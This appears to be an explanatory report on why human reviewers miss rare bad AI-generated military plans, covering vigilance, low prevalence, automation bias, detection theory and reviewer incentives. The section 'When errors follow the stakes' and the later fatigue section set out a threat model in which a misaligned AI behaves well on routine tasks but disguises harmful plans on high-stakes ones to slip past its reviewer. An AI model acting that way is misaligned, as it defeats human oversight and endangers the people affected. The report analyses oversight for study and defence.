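# Vigilance and low base rates in human review of mostly correct AI plans

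## The review task and how it can fail

Many AI systems now propose actions that a person must approve. This reviewer's job is to stop the bad proposals. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that having a "human in the loop" remains one of the most common ways policymakers and industry leaders describe AI oversight. The arrangement has a weakness that may grow as the systems improve. A good system seldom proposes anything bad, so the reviewer has to find the few bad proposals in a long run of good ones. Psychologists have studied people's trouble with such tasks since the Second World War, when radar operators tended to miss signals towards the end of their watches.

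### An officer and a thousand plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, called DASH, in which software drafted military "courses of action", plans that set out which aircraft, weapons and supporting forces go where, and when. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third experiment AI tools drafted plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* adds that the winning tool came from a single vendor, which had cleaned and prepared the data before running the software on the problem, and that the whole exercise was a two-week sprint. "Viable" here means roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, so a viable plan can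 still be a disaster.

Suppose an officer reviews plans from a later and better version of such a tool. Each plan consists of a route on a map, a list of aircraft and weapons, timings, a risk estimate and a few paragraphs of reasons. The officer reads it and approves or rejects it. After several hundred sound plans in a row, the officer receives one that looks like the others on the screen but would strike a radar station in the early-warning network of a nuclear-armed neighbour.

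Checking plans takes time, which the tool is meant to save. In DASH-2, the second experiment, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). If the officer spends two minutes on each of those ten plans, the review takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write their three. At that rate, a thousand plans take more than 33 hours. The officer can read faster, but the errors in DASH-2 were the kind that a fast reader misses, such as a failure to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

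Reviewers are likely to face more pressure to read plans quickly. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planner that aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The Army took it to a large exercise in July 2026. In June, Tucker (2026) reported a similar aim for targeting in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that such targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

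The officer gets little feedback on whether a decision was right. Nobody carries out a rejected plan, so a mistaken rejection leaves hardly any trace beyond the delay. The outcome of an approved plan is an unreliable guide, because a mission can fail through bad luck or enemy action even when the plan was sound, and can succeed despite a bad plan. In many laboratory studies, by contrast, observers are told after every trial whether they were right. This difference matters when applying those studies, because feedback changes how readily people report a rare target, according to the survey of earlier work in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

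Each decision the reviewer makes has one of four outcomes. In the invented counts below, ten of 1,000 plans are bad, and the reviewer stops seven of them.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plan | 7 hits | 3 misses | 10 |
| Sound plan | 20 false alarms | 970 correct rejections | 990 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

A hit means stopping a bad plan, a miss means approving one, and a false alarm means stopping a good plan. A "correct rejection" means approving a good plan. The term is awkward here because it comes from detection research, where the observer correctly rejects the idea that a target is present. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of reviewed items that are bad, here 1%. Real base rates can be lower. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women who attend breast screening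 in North America.

The reviewer in the table is right 977 times in 1,000. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 990 times, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of the job. The miss rate (3 of 10) and the false-alarm rate (20 of 990, or 2%) are better measures. In detection theory, these rates determine the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell bad plans from good, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they demand before calling a plan bad. Twenty of the 27 rejections are mistaken, which could cause social difficulty because the people waiting for the plans will find that the reviewer is usually wrong to object.

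Measuring a real reviewer's miss rate is harder than the table makes it look. If one plan in 1,000 is bad, a headquarters would have to process about 10,000 plans to get ten bad ones, and it would then need a way to identify those ten without relying on the reviewer.

### Four ways to miss the bad plan

The officer might approve the strike on the radar station because it is the sixth hour of the shift. Vigilance decrement is the decline in detection the longer someone monitors. Because it is caused by the length of the watch, the natural remedies are shorter shifts, breaks and a relief officer. An officer with only this problem would have caught the error in the plan during the first half-hour.

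A well-rested reviewer may also miss a bad plan, because they have stopped expecting to find one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been on the task. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists had raised the problem earlier, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) brought it into experimental psychology with *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Caruso and colleagues report that experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40% by changing prevalence alone. Rest breaks don't change how often bad plans turn up, so a remedy has to make them less rare or make them seem less rare to the reviewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes one such attempt and calls the effect stubborn.

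The officer may also rely too much on the tool because of their opinion of it. This over-reliance takes two forms. One is automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has been reliable. Definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds broad agreement on the elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse because of it. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. For example, an officer who is also answering the radio skips the target list because the tool's lists have always been right. Relieving the officer of the radio might help, and so might seeing the tool get a target list wrong.

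The other form of over-reliance is automation bias, which means following a system's advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition that covers two errors: overlooking a problem because the automation did not detect it (omission) and following a wrong recommendation (commission). An officer who never opens the target list is complacent, while one who opens it, has a doubt about the radar station, and drops the doubt on seeing that the tool rates the risk as low is showing automation bias.

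A rested, suspicious officer can read every line and still approve the plan, because the error isn't visible on the screen. The database behind the tool wrongly lists the station as the enemy's, and the plan follows correctly from the database. Reading the plan more carefully cannot help the officer, who needs information from outside it, such as a second source on who owns the station. Passi and Singh, who did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describe the same difficulty with research agents, whose work may contain assumptions, shortcuts or substitutions that are invisible in the final result. Whether an error is visible also depends on who is reading. The sensor errors in DASH-2 would be plain to someone who knew the sensors and had the forecast, but probably to few others.

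Popular accounts often merge these causes. One online glossary, *Automation Complacency*, gives "vigilance decrement" as another name for complacency. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, puts both long hours of monitoring and the trust that comes from reliability under the heading of complacency. The professional literature merges them too. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes complacency as worst when the system has generally been reliable, the clinician has several tasks at once and the shift is nearly over. That may describe the worst case accurately, but a hospital can't tell from it whether to change the rota, the workload or the clinicians' view of the software. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* separates the two, treating the loss of detection with time on task as one thing and the complacency of operators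 with highly reliable systems as "another reality".

People can have several of these problems at once, and researchers dispute the boundary between the effects of rarity and attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some people and 50% for others, and after a quarter of the trials the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. They did not claim that it accounts for all of it, partly because the statistical margins were often small. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes studies with a different design, which mix a common target and a rare one in the same session so that the observer's vigilance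 must be the same for both. Observers generally still do worse on the rare target, which suggests that lapses of attention cannot be the whole explanation.

Rarity and complacency are even harder to separate in plan review, because a tool with a good record rarely produces bad plans. One could separate their effects by showing reviewers the same plans, at the same base rate, but attributing them to human staff. Any drop in checking caused by trust in the machine should then disappear, leaving the effect of rarity.

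### When errors follow the stakes

So far, this section has treated bad plans as accidents. People who study AI safety worry most about a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might behave well on almost every task, either because its aims rarely conflict with its users' aims or because good work keeps it in use. On the few tasks where a bad plan would serve its own aims, it would propose one and make it look sound. This is a threat model, a description of what could go wrong, and not a claim about the tools in the DASH experiments.

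Random errors, by contrast, are no more likely in high-stakes plans than in others. Suppose two tools each draft 1,000 plans, of which ten are high-stakes. Tool A makes errors at random in 1% of its plans, so it produces about ten bad plans in all and an average of 0.1 bad plans among the ten high-stakes ones. Tool B produces only one bad plan, but it is always a high-stakes one. Tool B is more accurate (99.9% against 99%) but produces, on average, ten times as many bad high-stakes plans.

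The expected loss from a plan is *p* × *m* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the plan is bad, *m* is the probability that the reviewer misses it if it is bad, and *L* is the damage it would do. The total expected loss is the sum of these products over all plans. Average accuracy gives only the average of *p*. If *p* is high exactly where *L* is high, and the system also raises *m* by making those plans look sound, then average accuracy is a very poor guide to the total expected loss.

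If errors were random, 1,000 sound plans in a row would justify 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. That inference assumes that the next plan resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter. A system that behaves differently when the stakes are high violates this assumption, so its long record of sound plans loses much of its value as evidence.

Honest errors are not always random either. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a usually reliable diagnostic model that meets an unfamiliar kind of case and confidently but wrongly predicts a low risk of malignancy. Such errors cluster in unfamiliar situations, which in war may be the important ones. The threat model also assumes that someone has disguised the errors to get past the reviewer, which is not true of honest errors.

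### From the radar screen to the written plan

Most of what psychologists know about catching rare events comes from tasks very different from the officer's. A radar blip appears only briefly, and an operator who looks away misses it. The officer has a written plan that stays on the desk, and can set the pace when the war allows it, reread a paragraph or telephone the intelligence cell. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* raises this difficulty even for a much smaller step, applying findings from watchkeeping experiments with fleeting signals to medical and security images, which stay in view until the expert moves on.

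The content of the task also differs. Someone looking for a T among Ls knows what a T looks like, and the experimenter knows whether there was one. A disastrous plan has no such template, and two competent officers may disagree about whether a given plan is bad. The plan also comes with an argument in its favour. Hallsworth suggests that the fluent, carefully hedged explanations of language models encourage the reviewer to relax, as if a second supervisor were already checking the plan. The officer may well do more than approve or reject. One participant in DASH 3, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called the AI's output "a solid starting point to build from", and someone reworking a plan presumably reads it more closely than someone simply approving it.

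It is unclear whether these differences make a reviewer more or less likely to miss a bad plan. A reviewer who sets the pace can slow down for a doubtful plan but can also hurry through the fortieth plan of the morning. Reading for sense may hold attention better than watching a screen does, but a plan, unlike a radar blip, can be persuasive. It is also unclear whether an officer who reads plans for a living misses the rare bad one as often as an observer searching for a T, and whether the time of day, the base rate and the tool's record matter as much when the reviewer is judging an argument.

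## What detection theory and the cost of checking predict

The reviewer in the table stopped seven bad plans out of ten and rejected 2% of the sound ones. A more nervous reviewer would have rejected more plans of both kinds, while a more expert one would have stopped more bad plans without rejecting more sound ones. Signal detection theory separates expertise from nervousness. Engineers developed it for radar in the 1940s and 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it to study how people judge faint sights and sounds. It also implies that when bad plans are rare, even an ideal reviewer would miss most of them under some conditions.

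### Two overlapping curves

Suppose that reading a plan leaves the officer with a level of suspicion that a single number can represent. Bad plans arouse more suspicion on average, but a sound plan may take an odd route for a good reason, and a bad one may look routine. Plotting how often each level of suspicion occurs, for sound and bad plans separately, gives two bell curves, with the curve for bad plans further to the right. Where the curves overlap, the officer can't be sure whether a plan is sound.

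Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The curves coincide at d′ = 0, where the officer is guessing, and barely overlap at d′ = 4. The criterion, *c*, is the level of suspicion above which the officer rejects a plan. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, describe the standard version of the theory, in which both curves are normal and equally wide, and *c* is zero midway between the peaks. A positive *c* means that the officer rejects a plan only when suspicion is higher than at that midpoint.

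The hit rate is the share of the bad-plan curve that lies to the right of the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound-plan curve that lies to the right of it. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*, then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − *c*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − *c*)

Raising the criterion *c* lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. An observer of fixed sensitivity therefore cannot reduce misses without increasing false alarms, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*.

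The same formulas can be inverted to calculate d′ and *c* from a reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates. If *z* is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), and *c* is minus half the sum of the same two terms. For the reviewer in the table, with 70% hits and 2% false alarms, d′ is about 2.57 and *c* about 0.76. A colleague who rejects 90% of bad plans and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a *c* of 0. The two are about equally good at telling bad plans from sound ones, and the colleague catches more bad plans by rejecting plans more readily.

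### Where an ideal reviewer draws the line

The best place for the criterion depends on the base rate and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the base rate, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost per plan is then

*p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Moving the criterion slightly to the right saves a few false alarms and adds a few misses. At the best point, the saving and the extra cost exactly cancel. That happens where the height of the bad-plan curve, divided by the height of the sound-plan curve, equals

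β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

This ratio of heights is a likelihood ratio. It measures how many times likelier that level of suspicion is if the plan is bad than if it is sound. With two normal curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line along the scale, by d′ for each unit, so the best criterion is

*c* = ln β / d′

The table below applies these formulas to a reviewer with a d′ of 2, a value chosen only for illustration.

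| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best β | Best *c* | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 99 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 | 4.61 | 0.02% | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 700 | 14 | 1.33 | 37% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

If half the plans are bad, and approving a bad plan is as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the ideal reviewer catches 84% of the bad plans. If one plan in 100 is bad, the same reviewer should catch only about 10%, even though their ability and the harm from each mistake haven't changed. Sound plans now outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so the reviewer should reject a plan only when the evidence against it is more than 99 times as likely to appear with a bad plan as with a sound one. With weaker evidence, the plan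 is still more likely to be sound than bad.

This minimises mistakes, although it looks perverse. In 1,000 plans with ten bad ones, the ideal reviewer misses about nine and raises, on average, half a false alarm. Keeping *c* at zero would cut the misses to fewer than two but add 157 false alarms. Approving everything unread would produce ten mistakes, so the ideal reviewer does only slightly better by reading all 1,000 plans.

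If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β returns to 1 and the hit rate to 84%. The reviewer's d′ is 2 in every row, so their attention and knowledge are unchanged. A person who misses most rare targets may therefore be responding rationally to the wrong stakes. According to Lynn and colleagues, the four outcomes in a typical detection experiment carry no particular value apart from feedback. In a headquarters, a false alarm brings an immediate complaint from the people waiting for the plan, while a miss may never be discovered. If the two feel about equally bad to the officer, the officer's hit rate will be 10%, even if the country's interests call for 84%.

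One can also work backwards from a reviewer's record to the stakes that would justify it. The reviewer who stopped seven bad plans in ten had a d′ of 2.57 and a *c* of 0.76, which gives a β of about 7. At a base rate of 1%, that criterion is best if a miss is about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable for a plan that would waste a supply flight, but it is far too low for a strike on the early-warning network of a nuclear-armed neighbour. The theory allows the criterion to vary between plans, so an officer who can see which plans carry the largest risks should be much more willing to reject those.

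Raising the stakes may not shift people's criterion as far as the formula implies. Observers usually shift it too little, a tendency that Locke and Robinson call conservatism, and Lynn and colleagues report that people do not adapt easily to payoffs. Conservatism has opposite effects in different rows of the table. It makes observers who face rare targets and equal costs catch more targets than the ideal reviewer would, but observers whom the experimenter has warned about costly misses catch fewer.

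### The price of caution

As bad plans become rarer, an officer who keeps the same chance of catching them rejects more sound plans for each bad one caught. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is bad and that the officer, still with a d′ of 2, insists on an 84% chance of catching it. The officer will then reject about 1,590 sound plans for every 10,000 reviewed, and any given rejection will have about one chance in 1,900 of being right. If human staff replaced each rejected plan in 19 minutes, the time they took in the third DASH experiment, they would spend about 500 hours replacing sound plans.

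A commander might reasonably refuse to accept this and limit false alarms to 1% of sound plans. That still means about 100 false alarms in 10,000 plans, and the chance of catching the bad one falls to about 37%. Urging the officer to be more careful doesn't help if that just means rejecting plans more readily, because false alarms would then exceed the limit.

Greater sensitivity does help. With the same 1% limit, a d′ of 3 gives 75% detection and a d′ of 4 gives 95%. A second source on who owns the radar station might give the officer such a gain. The disruption from a false alarm also depends on what happens after a rejection. A low criterion disrupts work less if the officer only sends the plan to a colleague for a closer look than if the staff must start again. But two people who read the same screen and share the same blind spot give less protection than two independent checks.

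The exact percentages at very low base rates depend on the shape of the curves' tails. Assuming the curves are normal is convenient, but verifying this for military plans would require a large collection of plans already known to be good or bad.

### When checking pays

Detection theory starts after the officer has read the plan. Before that, the officer has to decide how closely to read it, and reading takes time. Suppose that a check takes *V* minutes and finds any error that is there, and that an error which escapes costs *L* minutes to put right later. Without the check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The check is worth making only if this exceeds *V*, or in other words if

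*p* > *V*/*L*

If the check finds only a fraction *s* of errors, the threshold rises to *V*/(*sL*).

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how AI reviewers handle this choice. The drafts were short financial briefs with nine figures taken from the filings of three companies, and the experimenter had put one wrong figure into some of them. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its instructions set the time for looking up one line of a company's accounts at three minutes and the loss from letting an error through at ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes and missing an error would lose 600, so a full check saved time on average only when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

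When told the true error rate, the reviewer came close to this rule but departed from it in two ways. At an error rate of 2%, where a full check was not worth the time, the reviewer still made at least one lookup in about a quarter of reviews. The reviewer also checked everything or nothing in 96% of cases, although a partial check was sometimes better. A single lookup took three minutes and caught about a third of the planted errors, so its benefit slightly outweighed the time it took even at 2%. At error rates of 10% and above, the reviewer checked all nine lines in every review.

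A false error rate did more harm. Lijo told the reviewing model that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The model then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. Using the time values in the prompt, the model saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an average loss of 135 minutes. Since 3% is below the rule's 4.5% threshold, in most of these reviews the model applied the rule correctly to a wrong number. Adding an instruction to treat the record as unverified hardly changed the result. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

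The experiment tested one AI model with its costs written into its prompt, so it gives no direct evidence about people. It also can't test the low-prevalence effect, because the drafts in the 2% error-rate set contained no errors. But it shows that a reviewer who overrates a system can miss errors by never checking, even if they would recognise every error they looked at. The model corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure.

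A human reviewer can usually stop reading at any point, and Lijo also models that choice. A reader who searches steadily finds an error, if there is one, after five minutes on average. Repairing it takes ten minutes, while an error that escapes loses 600 minutes. The threshold is then much lower, at about 0.85%, because the first few minutes of checking are the most productive. Above the threshold, the reviewer should ideally spend five minutes multiplied by the natural logarithm of *p*/0.85%, which is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error and less than one minute when 1% do. Either way, about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but does not reduce errors in the finished work until they become so rare that checking stops.

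For the officer with a thousand plans, the threshold depends mainly on the size of the disaster. If one plan in 10,000 is bad and a two-minute reading would certainly reveal it, the reading is worthwhile when a bad plan would do more harm than losing 20,000 minutes of work, or about 333 hours. If the reading catches only 37% of bad plans, the break-even point rises to about 900 hours. The harm from a strike that risks nuclear war far exceeds both figures, so the country has strong reason to want each plan read.

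To stop reading plans, a headquarters would have to know that the error rate was below its threshold, which it can learn only by checking plans. Lijo calculates that auditing about 67 drafts and finding no errors is enough to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 4.5%. For a threshold of one in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 30,000 drafts.

### Paying someone to look

The country benefits when the officer reads carefully, but the officer has to do the work. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party wants another to make an effort but can't see whether they do. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School applied the idea to people who oversee AI. They concluded that keeping a reviewer working costs more as the AI becomes more reliable, and called this the human-AI contracting paradox.

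Suppose that reading a plan carefully takes effort a reviewer values at $2 and reveals any error, while skimming takes no effort and reveals none. The employer can't see how closely anyone reads, so it pays a bonus for every plan that proves correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a skimmer earns the bonus on 90% of plans and a careful reader earns it on all of them. Careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $200. If it is wrong once in 10,000 plans, the bonus must be at least $20,000, and the employer pays it on nearly every plan.

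*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the amount required grows in proportion to 1/*p*. It treats Bastani and Cachon's finding as a special case. The paper also considers schemes in which the employer can check a random sample, pay for reaching a target score, or compare reviewers with one another. The required pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but for a reviewer who values every extra dollar equally, the minimum proved for these schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Between an error rate of 10% and one of 1 in 10,000, that minimum rises fourfold, while 1/*p* rises a thousandfold. The pay actually required may be well above the minimum, but the thousandfold increase is a result about linear payments, not about every possible contract.

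The result depends on Yin and colleagues' assumptions that reviewers dislike effort, know the AI's error rate and care only about their pay and effort. They also assume that the employer can't observe effort, pays only according to whether results are correct, and can't set pay below zero. The limit on pay matters because if the employer in the example could fine the reviewer $20,000 for each missed error, careful readers would never pay the fine, and the employer would only have to pay them $2 for their effort. Few employees could pay such a fine or would accept the job. Military discipline is closer to a system of fines, since an officer can lose a career over one approval. But punishment deters skimming only if someone discovers the miss and traces it to the officer.

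Real reviewers also have motives that the model leaves out, such as professional pride and fear of killing the wrong people. Knowledge at Wharton, in a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but a theorem about bonuses can't prove it. The model identifies a pressure to skim, and only observation can show how far people give in to it. People may also misjudge the error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds on Bastani and Cachon by studying how workers' mistaken beliefs about what the AI can do affect their effort and the team's performance.

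In the example, the required pay is the cost of effort divided by *p*, so halving the effort of a check halves the pay. This fits Cachon's advice, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, that firms should make inspection faster or easier. It also helps if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is bad, but all the bad plans fall within a recognisable 1% of the total. The error rate within that group is 10%, and a $20 bonus is enough again. An employer who can do neither may prefer to trust the AI completely or to choose a less reliable one that keeps staff alert. Knowledge at Wharton lists both among the choices that rational managers might make.

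Yin and colleagues propose a way to keep reviewers careful without making the AI less reliable. The employer deliberately inserts errors into a small, random share of the AI's outputs and pays reviewers a bonus for correcting them. In the example, the employer could plant errors in 2% of plans and pay $100 for each one that the reviewer finds. Careful reading then earns an average of $2 per plan, which is enough to compensate for the effort, and the cost stays the same however reliable the AI becomes. Ordinary spot checks don't achieve this, because the AI is usually right on the plans that the employer checks. The scheme assumes that reviewers can't tell which plans contain planted errors, since a reviewer who can will work hard on those plans and skim the rest.

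### Fatigue, lost skill and an opponent

All these formulas assume that d′, *c* and the cost of another minute's reading stay fixed throughout a shift, but real reviewers get tired and their attention wanders. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to sustained attention, using d′ and *c* to describe how performance declines. A reviewer who catches fewer bad plans in the sixth hour may have become worse at telling them from sound ones (a lower d′) or less willing to reject anything (a higher *c*). The hit rate alone can't distinguish between these, but the false-alarm rate can help. If false alarms fall along with hits, the reviewer has probably become more reluctant to object.

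The formulas also leave out learning. Reviewers' skill depends partly on having dealt with failures, and a reliable AI provides few of them. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people gain skill when they work on cases where the AI fails and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which they learn from failures and γ is the rate at which disuse erodes their skill. If φ is 100 times γ, for example, people must work on about 9% of cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, half when it fails on 1%, and 91% when it fails on 0.1%. This result assumes that checking a correct answer teaches less than diagnosing a failure, and it disappears if both teach equally well. If the assumption holds, a d′ measured when the AI was worse will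 overstate the reviewer's ability after the AI improves.

The formulas assume that the curve for bad plans stays fixed while the reviewer chooses a criterion. An opponent such as a misaligned AI would shift that curve toward the curve for good plans by making its bad plans look sound. If that reduced d′ from 2 to 0.5, an officer working to the 1% limit on false alarms would catch about 3% of such plans instead of 37%.

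## Laboratory watchkeeping experiments: detection over time

During the Second World War, observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a survey of the research written with tank crews in mind. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on in 1943. His experiments established that detection falls during a watch, though psychologists still disagree about why.

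### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler device. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report the double jump. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes. That is about one movement in 100, the same base rate as in the table of 1,000 plans.

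Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour (some accounts give 10 to 15%), then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch. Later experiments with many other tasks showed a similar pattern. Teichner reviewed them in 1974 and found that the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Mackworth also varied the conditions of the watch. Observers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully. Waiting for a telephone message while watching the clock made others worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the message, which was to try harder, came after an hour. It isn't clear whether the encouragement or just the interruption helped. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, count the call as an interruption, like the rest break.

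A third group watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect. A headquarters that tells its reviewers to take special care during a crisis relies on much the same measure.

### What makes the decline steeper

Detection depends heavily on the event rate, which is the number of items per minute that the observer has to inspect, whether or not they are targets. At a high event rate, observers detect fewer targets, and their detection usually falls more steeply over time. The effect remains when experimenters keep the targets' share of events constant, so dilution of the targets does not fully explain it. Irregular timing also reduces detection, probably because observers can no longer rest between events.

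Fainter and shorter signals are easier to miss. Lengthening a signal improves detection, with diminishing returns, up to about four seconds. In one experiment with sounds, researchers raised the volume halfway through the watch, and listeners detected more signals for the rest of it.

Parasuraman argued in 1979 that memory matters too. In a "simultaneous" task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a "successive" task, the observer has to compare what they see with a remembered standard, as when both lights dim together. After reviewing earlier studies, Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls during a watch only when the task is both successive and fast-paced.

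He tested this with sounds. In the simultaneous version, listeners heard bursts of noise and had to report a tone hidden in some of them. In the successive version, they heard a series of tones and had to report any that were slightly louder. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes, and about one in 15 was a target. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and pace, but d′ fell only in the fast successive task.

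In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first part of the watch to the last by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.71. They also separated "sensory" tasks, such as judging brightness, from "cognitive" tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols.

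| Task | Pace | Material | Conditions | Average loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Slow | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Slow | Cognitive | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | Fast | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | Fast | Cognitive | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Slow | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Slow | Cognitive | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | Fast | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
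| Successive | Fast | Cognitive | 5 | 0.76 |

Parasuraman's rule predicts losses only in the last two rows. The successive sensory tasks fit it fairly well, with nearly twice the loss at the fast pace, but the simultaneous sensory tasks don't fit because they show large losses at both speeds. Some of the averages come from very few conditions. See and colleagues concluded that losses of sensitivity were much more common than earlier reviewers had believed.

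A later experiment further weakens the memory explanation. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement* (2018) compared simultaneous and successive tasks after matching how much participants had to take in visually and adjusting viewing times to make the tasks equally hard. The decline was the same size in both tasks.

### Worse judgement, more caution or an absent mind

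Researchers calculate all these losses of sensitivity from hits and false alarms, and they have disputed the calculation for 60 years. Until the early 1960s, most researchers counted only the signals that observers caught. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent suggested that observers become more reluctant to report a signal as a watch goes on (a higher *c*), but no worse at recognising one (an unchanged d′).

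Two 1963 papers reached opposite conclusions about why detections decline over time. Broadbent and Gregory found a rising criterion, although detections hardly fell in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes paused, and found that d′ fell. It fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, a design in which reluctance to report a signal can't affect the score.

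Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the base rate as well as the time on task, which makes their experiment especially relevant to plan review. Every two seconds, observers saw a row of six discs and had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of rows contained a larger disc, depending on the group. Observers made more hits and more false alarms where targets were more common, and both tended to fall over the session. Sensitivity did not change, but observers became less willing to report a target (their criterion rose). Those who saw few targets were more cautious from the start, and their criterion rose more.

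By 1977 the psychologist John Swets, one of the developers of detection theory, had reviewed some 30 further studies. He found that the criterion became stricter in study after study, while d′ fell significantly in only some of them, typically by about 20%. The 1995 meta-analysis then seemed to restore loss of sensitivity as a central explanation for the decline in detection.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged it again in 2016. They argued that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that observers make almost no false alarms, so the false alarm rate can't fall much further. Suppose, as an invented example, an observer's true d′ is 4 throughout, but *c* rises from 1 in the first half of the watch to 1.5 in the second. Hits fall from 84% to 69%. With 200 non-targets in each half, the observer will most likely make no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ can't use a rate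 of zero, so researchers often substitute half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.25%. The measured d′ then drops from about 3.8 to 3.3, although the observer has only become more cautious.

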